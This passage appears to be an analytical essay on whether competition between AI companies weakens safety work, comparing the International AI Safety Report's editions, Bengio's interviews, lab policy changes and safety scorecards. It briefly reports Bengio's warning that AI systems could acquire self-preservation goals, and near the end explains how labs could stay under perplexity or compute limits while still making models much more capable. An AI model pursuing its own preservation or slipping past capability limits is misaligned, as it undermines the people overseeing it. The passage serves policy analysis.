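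Jackson added an example that is not in the report's section on competition. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team for the safety of superintelligent AI, and several senior staff left amid concerns that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The example suggests that a leading company gave safety a lower priority, but competition may not have been the reason, because a company that wants revenue can put products first even without a close rival.

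Officials have said little about competition. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) opens with forewords from two ministers, Kanishka Narayan of the United Kingdom and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India, and neither mentions a race between companies or states. Narayan hopes that a shared understanding of AI will build trust and help people adopt it, and Vaishnaw wants countries to close the gaps in the evidence "alongside innovation". Even *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio's blog post about the interim report, refers only to "technical and societal risk factors" and does not name competition as one of them.

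OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2026 edition. The acknowledgements list only their names, so outsiders cannot tell whether any objected to the passage on competition.

### Bengio's own view

Bengio's personal statements go well beyond what he and his co-authors wrote. In May 2023, before he became chair, he told the Financial Times that the AI race was turning into "a vicious circle" and called the companies' competitive strategy "unhealthy", as Fortune (2023) reported. He had already signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. In 2025 he told the same newspaper that the race pushes leading labs towards capability without "enough emphasis and investment on research on safety", according to Fortune (2025).

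Bengio described this as already happening, which the January 2025 report does not do. In an interview covered by Fortune, he also argued that companies racing for dominance could bring humanity closer to extinction by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own. The report's passages on competition do not mention extinction.

Bengio also recommends ways to address this competition, which the report's rules forbid it from doing. TechRadar's *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI* covers an interview in which he urged countries to cooperate on enforcing AI regulation. According to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he argued at a 2026 summit in Copenhagen that racing is "a question of survival" even for companies whose leaders mean well, and that the only solution is to make rules for all of them. He holds, in effect, that the danger is greater than the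 report's cautious wording suggests. His view does not contradict the report, since the 2026 edition has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair.

If Bengio is right about survival, the race is close to the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a company that would disappear if it lost has little to gain from a rival's success. Events so far only partly support this. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short supplement to the main report, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Developers can evidently fall behind the leader and keep going. But the finding also means that rivals are close together, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a narrow lead makes precautions hard to keep up.

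### Do markets and liability reward safety?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a more optimistic account in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both contributed to the January 2025 report and the 2026 edition. Their essay is about AI in general and is not a reply to either report.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes race to the bottom on safety, citing American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early airlines. In their view, these races happened because companies could leave other people to bear the costs of poor safety, and ended when regulation made the companies bear them. They expect AI races to be confined to particular industries and to respond to the same remedies, including inspections, liability for harm and safety labels.

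Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety can also help a company win comes from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after a serious accident, and later closed its robotaxi business. Uber had a lax safety culture and eventually sold its self-driving unit. They believe safety was part of the reason for these results.

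This example involves only a few companies, and Cruise's customers did not punish it on their own, since a regulator took away its permit. The case therefore supports markets backed by regulators more than markets alone. Car crashes are also easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves when they contrast cars with social media, where harms are hard to trace and companies arguably did too little about safety.

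General-purpose AI looks more like social media in this respect. Liability can encourage safety only if courts can work out who was careless, and Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice. They also write that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that builds an application on it, and the user. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails, the victim may never learn which model was involved.

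Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then at OpenAI, took a position close to the January 2025 report's in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They recognised that customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to be careful, but argued that competition could still lead companies to spend too little on safety. On this view, the report's hedged wording is about right.

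Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical about the effect of competition between states. In 2025 they thought it unclear that either the United States or China had slowed its regulation of AI, despite talk of an arms race.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

Bengio's team published two supplements between the full editions, and neither discusses competition as a risk factor. But the Second Key Update describes a conflict between safety and sales that was missing from the January 2025 argument. Developers can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill, but this can "hinder commercial objectives". For example, customers pay for models that write good code, and the same ability can help someone break into computer systems. A developer that removed it would lose business to one that kept it.

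The 2026 edition returns to competition directly and rearranges the argument.

| | January 2025 report | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Second of four societal challenges | First of two challenges under "market failures" |
| Companies | Strong pressure can lead developers to do less about risk | Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals |
| States that fear falling behind | Mentioned in the executive summary, hardly at all in the section | Discussed next to companies |
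| States that attract companies with lax rules | Absent from the section | Mentioned as a problem that is harder to solve without coordination |
| Case from economics and other industries | Fixed costs, network effects, airlines and social media | Absent from the passage |
| Lack of direct studies of safety investment | Acknowledged | Absent from the passage |
| Reputation as a reason to invest in safety | Mentioned | Absent from the passage |

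Some of these changes are improvements. A market failure occurs when companies acting in their own interest produce a bad result for society. Economists usually discuss market failures together with possible remedies, so readers are less likely to see competition as a fixed obstacle. The passage on states also fills the gap between the summary and the main text of the January 2025 report. Leaving out the comparison with airlines helps too, because it did not fit very well.

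Bengio and colleagues describe another way competition can reduce safety. Companies keep details of their training data secret, partly to protect their advantage over rivals, which makes it harder for outside researchers to check how the data affects a model's safety. Even if a company tests its own model thoroughly, this secrecy could leave the public less safe because outsiders would have more trouble finding what the company missed.

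The evidence cited on competition has hardly changed. The works date from 2016 to 2024 and include the same three models of AI races that both earlier editions cited. The statement that governments "increasingly" see AI as strategically important rests on a 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Much of that paper is a warning that talk of a race can itself be dangerous.

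The source that most directly examines real companies is a 2024 review by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams. They sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic and considered which topics the companies had reasons to pursue. This can show which kinds of safety research a company is likely to neglect, but not whether it does less safety research when a rival catches up.

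Bengio and colleagues remain cautious, writing that firms "may" face disadvantages and that there is limited evidence on whether the safety measures companies have adopted work over the long term. But they dropped the caveat about whether competition weakens safety in the first place. Leaving it out would make sense if researchers had since measured that effect, but none of the works cited in the passage does so.

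### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

The most direct account of a company cutting safety work because of competition is a Financial Times article from April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside testers now had days to examine the latest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. The article attributed the change to pressure to release new models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

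This is what one would expect from the January 2025 report, and the article attributes it to competition. Still, the sources were anonymous and described only one company, and a week of automated testing might cover more than a month of manual testing. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much testing it would have done without close competitors.

Companies have also accounted for competition in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check that any change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm before making it, and to announce the change publicly. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause.

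Anthropic went further in February 2026, three weeks after the 2026 edition came out, when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to keep such commitments on its own while competitors pressed ahead. His account is stronger evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment than an outsider's guess about motives would be. However, the change to the promise does not by itself show that Anthropic did less safety work, and the company also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

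However, *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how three competing developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 without proof that they were needed. Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it applied the stricter protections. OpenAI did much the same for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, as did Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

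If competition always led companies to skip precautions, at least one of the three would probably have released its model without the extra protection. But these precautions may have lost them little business, since few customers want help with a biological weapon. Delaying a popular model for three months would be a harder test, because the company would lose more business.

Bengio and colleagues report in the Second Key Update that the number of companies with published safety frameworks also more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. This probably had less to do with market pressure than with the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 developers jointly promised to publish such frameworks. The increase fits the argument that companies commit to safety more easily when their rivals do the same, although publishing a framework is much easier than following it.

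Two scorecards compare companies more systematically. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies on 33 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta Ds, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek Fs.

All seven companies compete with one another, so competition alone cannot explain why their grades differ so much. The three highest grades went to companies at or near the front of the race. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict this, because a leader has more room to take precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor might argue instead that careful companies do better. Richer companies may also publish more about their safety work. A single set of grades cannot separate these explanations.

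Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues cite the study's finding that companies did best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content, and worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score for protecting weights was 17%.

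This result is hard to explain with a simple theory of competition. A company that fails to protect its weights may hand its most valuable product to a rival, so competition should make it more careful. The low score might mean that companies are careless even where caution would help them win. It might also mean that they have security measures the researchers couldn't count because they weren't public.

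### Could labs agree on limits?

If companies weaken their commitments because rivals press ahead, one remedy would be for the leading labs to agree on shared limits to how capable a model may be. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

But the labs would need a way to tell when a model had reached a limit. They might use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In the First Key Update, however, Bengio and colleagues found that many of the biggest recent gains had come from training done after a model has learned to predict text. One of the most important methods was reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. A lab could therefore keep a model's perplexity within the limit and still make the model much more capable.

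A limit on the computing power used to train a model would have a similar weakness. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when the model responds.

With a better measure, this kind of agreement could change what labs compete over. If a lab had to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past a limit, the first to do so could move ahead of the others, so wanting to win would give labs a reason to do more safety work. Someone outside the labs' control would have to judge the safeguards, because each lab would want its own to pass.
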